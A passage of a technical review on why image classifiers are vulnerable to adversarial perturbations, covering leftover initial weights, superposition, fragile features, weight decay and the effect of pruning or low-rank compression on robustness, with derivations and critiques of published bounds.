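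On MNIST the search usually ended much sooner, with fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 images. Most pixels in these images are almost pure black or white and can barely be made darker or lighter, respectively, so the search often ran into the pixel limits. The size of the vulnerable region depends on the data as well as on the network.

### Shared directions within larger regions

A network can be sensitive to a direction at one image and not at others, so the evidence for a small shared subspace is compatible with the evidence for many directions around each image. Suppose that each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has 50 sensitive directions. Five are the same for all images, and the other 45 are chosen at random for each image from the remaining 3,067 dimensions. A researcher who examined one image would count 50. If the researcher averaged over all the images instead, the network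 would seem to have only five, because any other direction would have an average squared overlap of only about 0.015 with an image's sensitive subspace.

The matrix N from 2016 is even more limited, because it contains only one vector for each image, the shortest way across the boundary. However quickly its singular values fall, they don't show anything about the second or the fiftieth shortest way. Paiton and colleagues draw the same distinction between their subspaces, which consist of directions that reach the nearest boundary for one input, and those of universal perturbations, which consist of directions that transfer across inputs.

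The lengths of the perturbations suggest that a universal perturbation can work on most images while being nearly perpendicular to the shortest perturbation for each of them. Jetley and colleagues report an average length of 64 for DeepFool perturbations of AlexNet on ImageNet. The universal perturbation for the closely related CaffeNet had a length of 2,000, about 31 times as long. To cross a flat boundary, a vector of that length needs only about 3% of its length along the image's own shortest perturbation. This is about 12 times the overlap that two random vectors would have in 150,000 dimensions, but it is still small.

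Measurements of curvature agree less well. The 2017 analysis found that boundaries bend towards images along the shared directions. Paiton and colleagues found that in ordinary networks the average curvature near images tends to be negative, meaning that the boundary bends away. An average over some 3,000 directions can be negative even if a few are strongly positive, and they did find both signs at every boundary point. But the average also tended to be negative within the subspaces of the ten closest directions, where one might have expected the shared positive curvature. Differences in method may be responsible. The earlier papers used different networks and several formulas for curvature, which Paiton and colleagues criticise for lacking a derivation. Or the shared directions may not be among the closest ones for a typical image, as the difference in length would also suggest.

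In the example with 1,000 images, removing the five shared directions would stop any universal perturbation that relied on them, but an attacker who could compute a new perturbation for each image would still have 45 directions to choose from.

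## Why does training leave such directions behind?

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it labels the training images correctly, but doesn't directly limit how strongly the network responds to changes that those images don't contain. One explanation for sensitive directions is that training leaves the random initial weights unchanged along input directions in which the data never vary. Another is that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature also affects the readings of others. An older, competing explanation is that the sensitive directions are patterns that help predict the label on ordinary images but are easy to alter.

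### Weights that training never changes

Images vary much more along some directions than along others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that in CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 95% of the variance. The paper studies an idealised case in which all the data lie exactly in a linear subspace P of the d-dimensional input space, so no training example has any component along the ℓ directions perpendicular to P.

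Their network has two classes, one output and m hidden units:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0).

Training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ, while the output weights uᵢ stay at +1/√m or −1/√m. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

Σⱼ cⱼ uᵢ 1[wᵢ·xⱼ > 0] xⱼ,

where the number cⱼ depends on the label of example xⱼ and the network's output for it, and the bracket equals 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Every term is a multiple of a training example, so the whole gradient lies in P. Now split wᵢ into a part pᵢ inside P and a part qᵢ perpendicular to it. Gradient descent changes pᵢ and leaves qᵢ at its random starting value, however long it runs. Because qᵢ·x = 0 for every x in P, the leftover part has no effect on accuracy either. It matters only when someone adds a perturbation that points out of P.

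With the standard initialisation, each coordinate of wᵢ has variance 1/d, so qᵢ has a squared length of about ℓ/d. At an input with k active units, the part of the network's gradient that points out of P is the sum of uᵢqᵢ over those units. The qᵢ are random and nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths of these terms roughly add, giving a total of about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that this part of the gradient has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and the data occupy only a small fraction of the dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.5, regardless of how large d is. An input whose values are around 1 has length of about √d, so in high dimensions a step that is small compared with the input could change the output a great deal.

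A large gradient doesn't prove that the label will change, because units may switch on or off along the way. A further theorem deals with this by constructing a perturbation z that does change the label, with

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label. Apart from its sign, which depends on the label, z points in the same direction for every input in P.

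The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. If the logarithm is natural, this allows at most eight hidden units for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and about 200 for inputs the size of an ImageNet photograph. The constants are also large. If a quarter of the units count towards k′ and the output is 1, the bound is at least 45, but an input of MNIST's size with values around 1 has a length of only 28. The theorem therefore explains how the vulnerability scales with dimension, but doesn't predict how vulnerable a practical network will be.

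Real images vary slightly in directions outside their main components, so gradients change the weights there. Even when the data lies exactly in P, the argument depends on using plain or stochastic gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately, which can move the weights out of P.

### Many unused directions, but one gradient

The network is not sensitive to all ℓ unused directions. It has a single output, so its Jacobian at any input is a single row. To first order, the output changes only with movement along that row. A random direction outside P has an overlap of only about 1/√ℓ with the part of the row outside P, so most perturbations that leave the data subspace are nearly harmless.

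The leftover part of the gradient changes from input to input, but it is always a combination of the same m vectors qᵢ. Suppose two inputs each activate half of the hidden units, independently. A quarter of the units are then active for both, and the leftover parts of the two gradients have a normalised inner product of about 0.5. The direction of z combines the leftovers of all the units, so its normalised inner product with each gradient's leftover part is about √(1/2), or 0.71. Random leftovers can therefore produce a sensitive direction that many inputs share, even though nothing in the data corresponds to it.

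### Smaller initial weights and L2 regularisation

Training never changes the leftovers, so they stay the size they were at initialization. Melamed and colleagues show that if the weights start with standard deviation β, the gradient outside P is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability as before. Making the initial weights a tenth as large makes this bound a tenth as large.

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the squared length of the weights. With step size η, each training step then multiplies qᵢ by 1 − ηλ, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of it remains after T steps. For example, with ηλ = 0.0001, 50,000 steps shrink qᵢ to about 0.7% of its initial size. The penalty shrinks pᵢ too, but the gradient from the data keeps moving pᵢ back towards values that classify correctly.

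Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of initial weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. When they reduced the initial size of the first-layer weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data both needed larger perturbations. Attacks confined to the 32 components needed perturbations of almost the same size as before. In this setting, weights left over from initialization therefore make the network more vulnerable, but they contribute little to its vulnerability along the data's own directions.

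### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that leftover weights would stop mattering if training ran to convergence. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing its other weights, so the leftover weights become a vanishing share of the total. The bound on z is consistent with this objection because the bound grows with the output N(x). But Melamed and colleagues note that the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, so training effectively stops once the smallest correct output reaches about log²d. Leftover weights can therefore still matter after a feasible amount of training, even if they would stop mattering in the limit.

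Haldar and colleagues propose a different reason for vulnerability along directions outside the data. An image's ambient dimension is the number of values it contains, and its intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of ways it can differ from similar images. For CIFAR-10, the ambient dimension is 3,072, and estimates of the intrinsic dimension from three methods fall between 9 and 32. In their model, the data form clusters of low intrinsic dimension, each with its own small random offset in the full space, and both layers of the network are trained. As the gap g between the two dimensions grows, the per-pixel change sufficient for an attack outside the clusters' main directions falls to zero, roughly in proportion to √(log g / g), while the sufficient change measured by Euclidean length levels off.

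This account differs from one based on leftover weights because the offsets help to predict the label. All the examples in a cluster share an offset and a label, so training gives weight to the offset. Training on the data then maintains the weights along the offset directions, which explains why smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness only slightly in the simulations by Haldar and colleagues.

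They added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the ambient dimension without adding information. The networks became easier to attack, and under a Euclidean budget the effect levelled off with wider borders, as the theory predicts. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but vulnerability to per-pixel attacks increased with resolution. This is weaker evidence, because under a per-pixel budget even a linear model can become more vulnerable as the number of pixels grows.

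### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the storage of more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in its activations. If feature i has value aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the layer's activation vector is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network projects this vector onto vⱼ and obtains

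aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The sum is interference from the other features. It disappears when all the directions are perpendicular, which is impossible if there are more features than dimensions.

Suppose a network represents three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so raising one feature by 1 raises its own readout by 1 and lowers each of the other readouts by 0.5. If only one feature is active, a rectified linear unit turns the negative readouts into zeros, and the network recovers all three values correctly. But if feature 1 has value 1 and an attacker raises the other two features by 0.4 each, the readout of feature 1 falls to 0.6, although feature 1 hasn't changed.

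Interference doesn't always cause misclassification. In this example, each readout equals 1.5 times the feature's value minus half the sum of all three values, so the largest readout always belongs to the largest feature. With four features pointing east, north, west and south, the largest readout can belong to a smaller feature. If the east feature is 1.0, the north feature is 0.8 and the others are zero, raising the west feature by 0.3 lowers the east readout to 0.7. The north readout stays at 0.8, so a classifier that picks the largest readout chooses north. In general, k classes fit into k − 1 dimensions without errors of this kind.

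*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but left open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments to networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Making features active less often increased superposition and, with one exception, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, but they showed that sparse autoencoders, which try to represent each activation with a few features, reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. This is consistent with more robust networks having less superposition, but other changes in the activations might also make them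 easier to reconstruct.

### Controlled bottlenecks and transfer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the correct class after any perturbation. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

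They show that, under a limit on Euclidean norm, the perturbation that most favours class t over class s is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), where Wₑ is the compressing matrix and w_t and w_s are the vectors that read out the two classes. Perturbations found by a standard gradient attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction this formula gives. This agreement is not very surprising, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network, and the attack follows gradients.

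The experiments that vary the amount of compression are better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| Size of the network's representation | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
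| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't account for the whole effect, although it rises along with the compression within each row and could by itself make the task harder. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

The arrangement of the features may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, all inner products between features are the same, so both networks have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds and varied how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, the arrangement depended largely on chance, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for each class tended to appear with the evidence for one partner class,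 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred.

### Vision transformers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the change in each class's score with the change predicted from the inner products between class vectors. They left out the original and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 2/255 per pixel.

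| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the layer widens, as the theory predicts. But part of this fall would be expected regardless of the theory. With only two dimensions, two numbers determine how a perturbation changes all ten scores to first order, so the observed and predicted patterns cannot differ much.

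Removing nearly all the pressure for superposition in this layer raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 30. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions rose from 50.2% to 77.2% along with clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. But the small gain under attack also counts against superposition in this layer as the main cause of the vulnerability. The experiment doesn't rule out interference between features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

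On CIFAR-10, class vectors had similar arrangements across seeds, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.99. But a transformer first trained on millions of other images reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class vectors were almost evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between seeds. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 have similar arrangements because the same pairs of classes are hard for them to tell apart.

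They also increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in transformers without a narrow layer. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Strong weight decay therefore seems to create a bottleneck even when the architecture has none.

### Useful but fragile features

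In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will also learn useful features that a small perturbation can reverse.

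Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks wrongly labelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in real images. This agrees with Jetley, Lord and Torr's finding that networks classify with the same directions that attacks exploit.

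Such patterns may still mean something to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of recognisable ones, such as a dog's nose. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features aren't the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. They cite adversarial examples made by Preetum Nakkiran that can't be used to train a new network to classify real images.

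### Observations that would separate the accounts

The weights left over from initialization are random, so they are unrelated in two networks initialized independently. A perturbation that exploits them in one network should work no better than noise in the other. Leftover weights therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples transferred between networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate sets of digit images, or why universal perturbations transfer between architectures.

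Some perturbations don't transfer, though, and leftover weights could contribute to those. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the altered images on four copies trained from other seeds. At a per-pixel budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful perturbations barely changed the copies' predictions, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The share at 3/255 fell to 16.2% with a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Crawford and colleagues therefore link the perturbations that don't transfer to sharp bends in the loss. Testing whether leftover weights also contribute would require varying the scale of the initial weights and measuring whether the share that doesn't transfer changes.

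Superposition and fragile features both predict transfer, so neither transfer nor the relabelling experiment can tell them apart. In the relabelling case, Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation exploiting superposition activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a network could learn from it. A better test is to give a network more dimensions while keeping the data the same. Robust accuracy should rise if interference causes the vulnerability, but not if fragile features do, because they would remain as predictive as before. The transformer results favour fragile features, but only for the last layer.

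### Does weight decay help or harm?

In the model of Melamed and colleagues, weight decay makes a network more robust by shrinking weights that have no role in classification. In the transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, weight decay reduces the number of dimensions the representation occupies, so features can interfere with one another more. Both effects could occur in one network, because the first involves input directions that the data don't use and the second involves activations that the network uses.

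The training settings suggest that shrinking unused weights further would have helped the transformers little. With the published learning rate and batch size, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about 0.5% of its initial value over the full 300 epochs, even at the lowest decay setting. Stronger decay could barely reduce such weights further, but it continued to reduce the number of dimensions in use. Moderate weight decay might therefore improve robustness and strong decay reduce it, although neither group tested this across the whole range.

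The evidence of harm is also less direct than the evidence of benefit. Melamed and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gradient outside the data subspace and, in small examples, saw the decision boundary move away from the data. In the weight-decay experiment, Stevinson and colleagues measured how strongly attacks correlated with the pattern of interference, not how often they succeeded. Explicitly narrowing the last layer had raised the same correlation while barely reducing accuracy under attack, so a similar rise under weight decay doesn't establish that robustness fell.

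## Does making a network compressible make it easier to fool?

Strong weight decay can reduce the number of dimensions a representation occupies as a side effect. Engineers often seek this reduction deliberately, because a smaller network needs less memory and runs faster. They may prune a network by deleting weights or whole neurons that contribute little, or replace each weight matrix with a low-rank one by dropping its smallest singular values. Both methods lose the least accuracy when a few neurons or singular values already dominate each layer, so engineers sometimes add a training penalty that encourages this concentration. Barsbey and colleagues argue that it also gives a network a few highly sensitive directions, but several earlier studies had found that sparse or low-rank networks were harder to fool. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the experimenters kept the total size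 of the weights fixed.

### Neuron and spectral compressibility

Barsbey and colleagues define compressibility for any list of numbers. A list is compressible with parameters k and ε if setting all but its k largest entries to zero removes a share ε of the total. A second quantity, the spread β, is the fraction by which the k-th largest entry falls short of the largest. For example, with k = 2, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose a seventh of their total, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second a spread of 0.

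Spectral compressibility applies this definition to a layer's singular values. Neuron compressibility applies it to the layer's neurons, measuring each by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. In a convolutional network, filters take the place of neurons.

Neither measure depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles every gain but leaves k, ε and β unchanged, so compressibility alone can't determine how strongly a layer amplifies its input. Barsbey and colleagues therefore write each of their bounds as a compressibility term multiplied by the layer's Frobenius norm.

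### Bounding the largest gain of a layer

Take a layer W with h singular values, σ₁ being the largest. Each of the top k values is at least (1 − β)σ₁, so together they add up to at least k(1 − β)σ₁. By the definition of ε, they also add up to 1 − ε times the sum of all h values. That sum is at most √h times the square root of the sum of squares, which is the Frobenius norm. Putting these steps together gives

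σ₁ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

With the Frobenius norm fixed, the right-hand side grows as fewer singular values dominate and as the spread among them widens.

With h = 100, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the factor in front of the Frobenius norm is 18/k. The spectral norm can then be at most 0.36 times the Frobenius norm if 50 singular values dominate, and at most 1.8 times if ten do. But no matrix has a spectral norm larger than its Frobenius norm, so the bound is uninformative whenever k is 18 or less. Such small values of k correspond to strong compression, which is the case the theory most needs to explain.

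The last step of the derivation causes the trouble. A sum reaches √h times the root of the sum of squares only if all h values are equal, and the singular values of a compressible layer are very unequal. Working with the top k squares avoids the problem. They add up to at least k(1 − β)²σ₁² and can't exceed the squared Frobenius norm, so

σ₁ ≤ ‖W‖_F / ((1 − β)√k).

This gives 0.28 for k = 50 and 0.63 for k = 10. Both limits are close to the largest possible values. Among all sets of 100 singular values with exactly these values of ε and β, the ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm lies between 0.14 and 0.27 for k = 50, and between 0.32 and 0.55 for k = 10. The more compressible layer always has the larger gain, so the claim is right in this example, even though it doesn't follow from the published bound.

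No upper bound could show it alone, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits stays the same. The appendix to the paper adds a lower bound,

σ₁ ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

In the example, hε² is exactly 1, so the lower bound is zero for every k. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.12 for k = 50 and 0.27 for k = 10. Any matrix with 100 singular values already has a lower bound of 0.1. When the new bound exceeds that minimum, it proves that concentration forces the largest gain up. This rarely happens in wide layers. With 2,000 singular values, the dominant ones must hold more than 97.8% of the total for the bound to be positive.

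For per-pixel attacks, the relevant gain is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, written ‖W‖_∞. It is the most that a neuron's input can change if every incoming value changes by at most 1. The corresponding bound is

‖W‖_∞ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√(hr) + hεᵣ)/k · ‖W‖_F,

where k now counts dominant neurons, r is the number of large weights in each neuron's row, and εᵣ is the relative size of the rest of the row. If the rows are dense, this bound also becomes uninformative at k = 18 in the example. The matching lower bound is about 0.9/k, which improves on the automatic minimum of 0.1 only if fewer than nine neurons dominate.

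Because of the factor r, the upper bound halves if only 25 of the 100 weights in each row are nonzero. The theory therefore predicts that scattering zeros within the rows makes per-pixel attacks harder, whereas concentrating weight in a few neurons makes them easier.

### Alignment between layers and the robustness bound

The product of the layers' spectral norms is too pessimistic when neighbouring layers are misaligned, so Barsbey and colleagues correct it with an alignment term for each pair:

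A = max over D of ‖√Σ′ V′ᵀ D U √Σ‖₂ / √(σ₁σ₁′) + R.

U and Σ contain the top k output directions and singular values of the first layer, and V′ and Σ′ contain the top k input directions and singular values of the next. D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are active. If each layer has one dominant direction, the first term is the largest overlap, over all activation patterns, between the output direction that the first layer amplifies most and the input direction that the next layer amplifies most. The remainder R accounts for the other directions. If A exceeds 1, the bound uses 1 instead.

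R shrinks slowly as the layers become more compressible, because it contains the square root of each layer's ratio of the first discarded singular value to the largest. Suppose two layers each have one dominant singular value, on perpendicular axes, and the others are 1% as large. The true combined gain is 1% of the product of the spectral norms, but R is 0.21, so the corrected bound falls only to 21% of the product. For two mismatched layers like diag(1.9, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36), R is above 1 and the correction has no effect.

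Multiplying the layer bounds and the alignment terms gives an upper bound L̂ on the Lipschitz constant of everything before the final linear layer. For a classifier with two classes and logistic loss, it follows that

average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + δ · L̂ · ‖C‖₂,

where δ is the Euclidean budget and C contains the final layer's weights. The attack can move the last representation by at most δL̂, the final layer turns this into a score change of at most ‖C‖₂ times as much, and the logistic loss never rises faster than the score changes.

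To test the bound, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the rank of the hidden layers. The bound was about ten times the measured gap between the two losses, but its correlation with the gap was 0.947. This is weaker evidence for the bound than it seems, because the networks differed mainly in rank, and any quantity that changes steadily with rank would have correlated strongly with the gap. The alignment terms showed no consistent trend, so most of the bound's predictive power probably came from the layers' norms.

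### Experiments at a fixed weight scale

The cleanest experiment used MNIST and a network with a single hidden layer of 400 units. Barsbey and colleagues added a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) and rescaled the hidden layer to the same Frobenius norm after every training step, so the penalty could change the relative sizes of the singular values but not their overall scale. As the penalty grew stronger, the networks needed fewer singular values to keep their accuracy, but their accuracy under attack fell sharply.

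A larger gain need not cause errors if the layer amplifies the image as much as the perturbation. Barsbey and colleagues therefore measured how far each attack moved the hidden representation relative to the original representation's length. As compressibility rose, this ratio increased and the perturbations aligned more closely with the top singular directions. They also compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one made compressible by the penalty and one trained without it. Across 100 images, perturbations of the ordinary network were spread over its first 20 singular directions, while those of the compressible network clustered on a few. A black-box attack that estimated gradients from random queries also converged on these directions, but in their example it took about 200 steps, compared with six for a white-box attack.

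They then trained deeper networks on CIFAR-10, with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and fixed Frobenius norms. Some had low-rank layers, and others were trained with a group lasso penalty, which pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. In both cases, robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose. The share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack also fell, so a loss of clean accuracy can't account for the result.

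For ResNet18, the researchers replaced the fixed norm with ordinary weight decay and used a version of group lasso that doesn't depend on scale. Stronger compressibility again lowered robustness, as it did for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide ResNet on photographs of house numbers. In ResNet18 and the wide ResNet, but not in VGG16, a weak neuron penalty slightly raised robust accuracy before stronger penalties lowered it. The main pattern in ResNet18 held under four other attacks, including Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The compressible networks are therefore unlikely to have looked weaker only because their gradients were easier to follow.

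### Pretrained models and transfer

The vulnerability also appeared when Barsbey and colleagues applied the penalty only during fine-tuning. The table shows results for a Swin Transformer, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on the house-number photographs. The last column is the difference in average loss, which their theory bounds for two-class networks.

| Strength of neuron penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss under attack minus clean loss |
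|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% | 0.517 |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% | 0.530 |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% | 0.726 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 0.792 |

Clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points while robust accuracy fell by 30, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would have seen almost no change. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 38.3% to 11.1%, but clean accuracy fell more, from 92.0% to 82.9%.

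Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on captioned photographs. They then had it classify ImageNet pictures by choosing the best-matching class description for each, without training on those classes. Stronger sparsity penalties during fine-tuning again made its classifications easier to disrupt.

Compressible networks were still less robust after adversarial training. When perturbed images made up half of every training batch, all the ResNet18 networks became more robust, but the relative gap between the compressible ones and the rest stayed about the same. In another experiment, the researchers trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with different neuron penalties, froze everything except the final layer, and trained a new final layer on CIFAR-10. The more compressible the frozen part was, the less robust the new classifier was. A weakness acquired on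 one task can therefore carry over to later tasks that reuse the same representation.

The theory also predicts that enlarging weights raises all gains together, while concentrating them creates a few directions that stand out for every image. As predicted, only concentration made the fully connected networks and a ResNet18 vulnerable to universal perturbations. Conversely, training on universal perturbations reduced the spread β much more than training on ordinary adversarial examples did. Together, these results are some of the best evidence that concentrated weights create directions shared across images.

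Larger weights still made attacks on individual images easier. The fully connected networks had rectified linear units and no bias terms, so scaling up all of a trained network's weights by the same factor scales every class score equally and changes no label. The larger norm must therefore have had its effect during training, perhaps by letting the networks reach a low loss before their representations had separated the classes well.

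### Studies in which low rank or sparsity helped

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the same nuclear-norm penalty and reached the opposite conclusion. They had noticed that adversarial training made some weight matrices sparser and lowered their effective rank, defined as the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm. They then tried to produce both properties without adversarial training by combining the nuclear-norm penalty with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1).

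Their MNIST network had five hidden layers of 20 units each, and their clothing classifier was a small convolutional network. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.05 fooled the ordinarily trained versions of both on nearly every image they had classified correctly. The penalties substantially reduced the attacks' success rate. In the clothing network, strengthening only the nuclear-norm penalty reduced it further, but accuracy on clean images fell from 90.4% with ordinary training to 84.0% at the strongest setting. Adversarial training gave better robustness, with a clean accuracy of 86.4%.

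The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict. Langenberg and colleagues counted the correctly classified images that an attack caused the network to misclassify, while Barsbey and colleagues reported, among other measures, the proportion that stayed correctly classified. Each of these can be calculated from the other, yet the two papers found opposite effects on robustness.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned the smallest individual weights in rounds, retraining the network after each round. Pruning made networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 more robust to both per-pixel and Euclidean attacks, up to a point. With further pruning, robustness fell, sometimes before clean accuracy did. Robustness also rose and then fell when they used a penalty to make activations sparse instead of pruning weights. The table shows the results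 for two MNIST networks without the penalty and at two levels of activation sparsity.

| Network | Inactive units before the last layer | Accuracy under per-pixel attack | Average Euclidean length needed to fool it | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 45.3% | 28.6% | 1.32 | 98.2% |
| Fully connected | 75.9% | 39.9% | 1.59 | 98.3% |
| Fully connected | 95.2% | 21.0% | 1.14 | 98.0% |
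| Convolutional | 51.3% | 73.9% | 2.78 | 99.1% |
| Convolutional | 97.5% | 77.3% | 3.17 | 99.2% |
| Convolutional | 99.6% | 67.4% | 2.08 | 99.1% |

The best level of sparsity differed greatly between the two networks, so no single level marks the turning point. The effect of sparsity can also depend on the attack. A fully connected network with 98.2% of its weights removed had 38.2% accuracy under a per-pixel attack, compared with 26.6% for the dense original, but smaller Euclidean perturbations were enough to fool it than to fool the original.

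Guo and colleagues also offer a supporting theorem, but it is weaker evidence than these experiments. They prove that randomly deleting more weights lowers a bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant. In the proof, the bound falls only because deleting weights makes it more likely that every unit in the last hidden layer is inactive. Such a network gives the same output for every input, so an attacker can't change the output, but the network can't classify anything either.

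*Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) found a different benefit of removing weights. Adversarially trained networks usually resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones, and removing a suitable share of weights narrowed this gap. The paper removed individual weights and left removing whole channels and blocks to future work, so its results don't contradict the finding that concentrating weight in a few neurons does harm even under adversarial training.

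Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) applied low-rank compression to LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 models and report that it generally improved adversarial robustness. They measured the drop in accuracy between ordinary sentences and a ready-made set of altered ones, which were not designed to fool the compressed models. This drop can also shrink when a model makes more mistakes on both sets. For example, if compression lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on ordinary sentences and from 50% to 45% on altered ones, the drop shrinks from 40 points to 25.

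Compressing a finished model differs from training one to be compressible. When Asante and colleagues truncate a matrix by plain singular value decomposition, its largest singular value stays the same, and so does the layer's greatest gain. The mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues describe therefore gives no reason to expect harm from that step alone.

### Why the results differ

Low rank increases a layer's greatest gain, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a perturbation, only when the remaining singular values grow to compensate for the lost ones. Suppose a layer of width 100 has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. Its greatest gain is 1, the same as the identity matrix's, so it never lengthens a perturbation. Its Frobenius norm is only about 3.2, compared with 10 for the identity. Rescaling the layer to a Frobenius norm of 10 raises its greatest gain to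 about 3.2.

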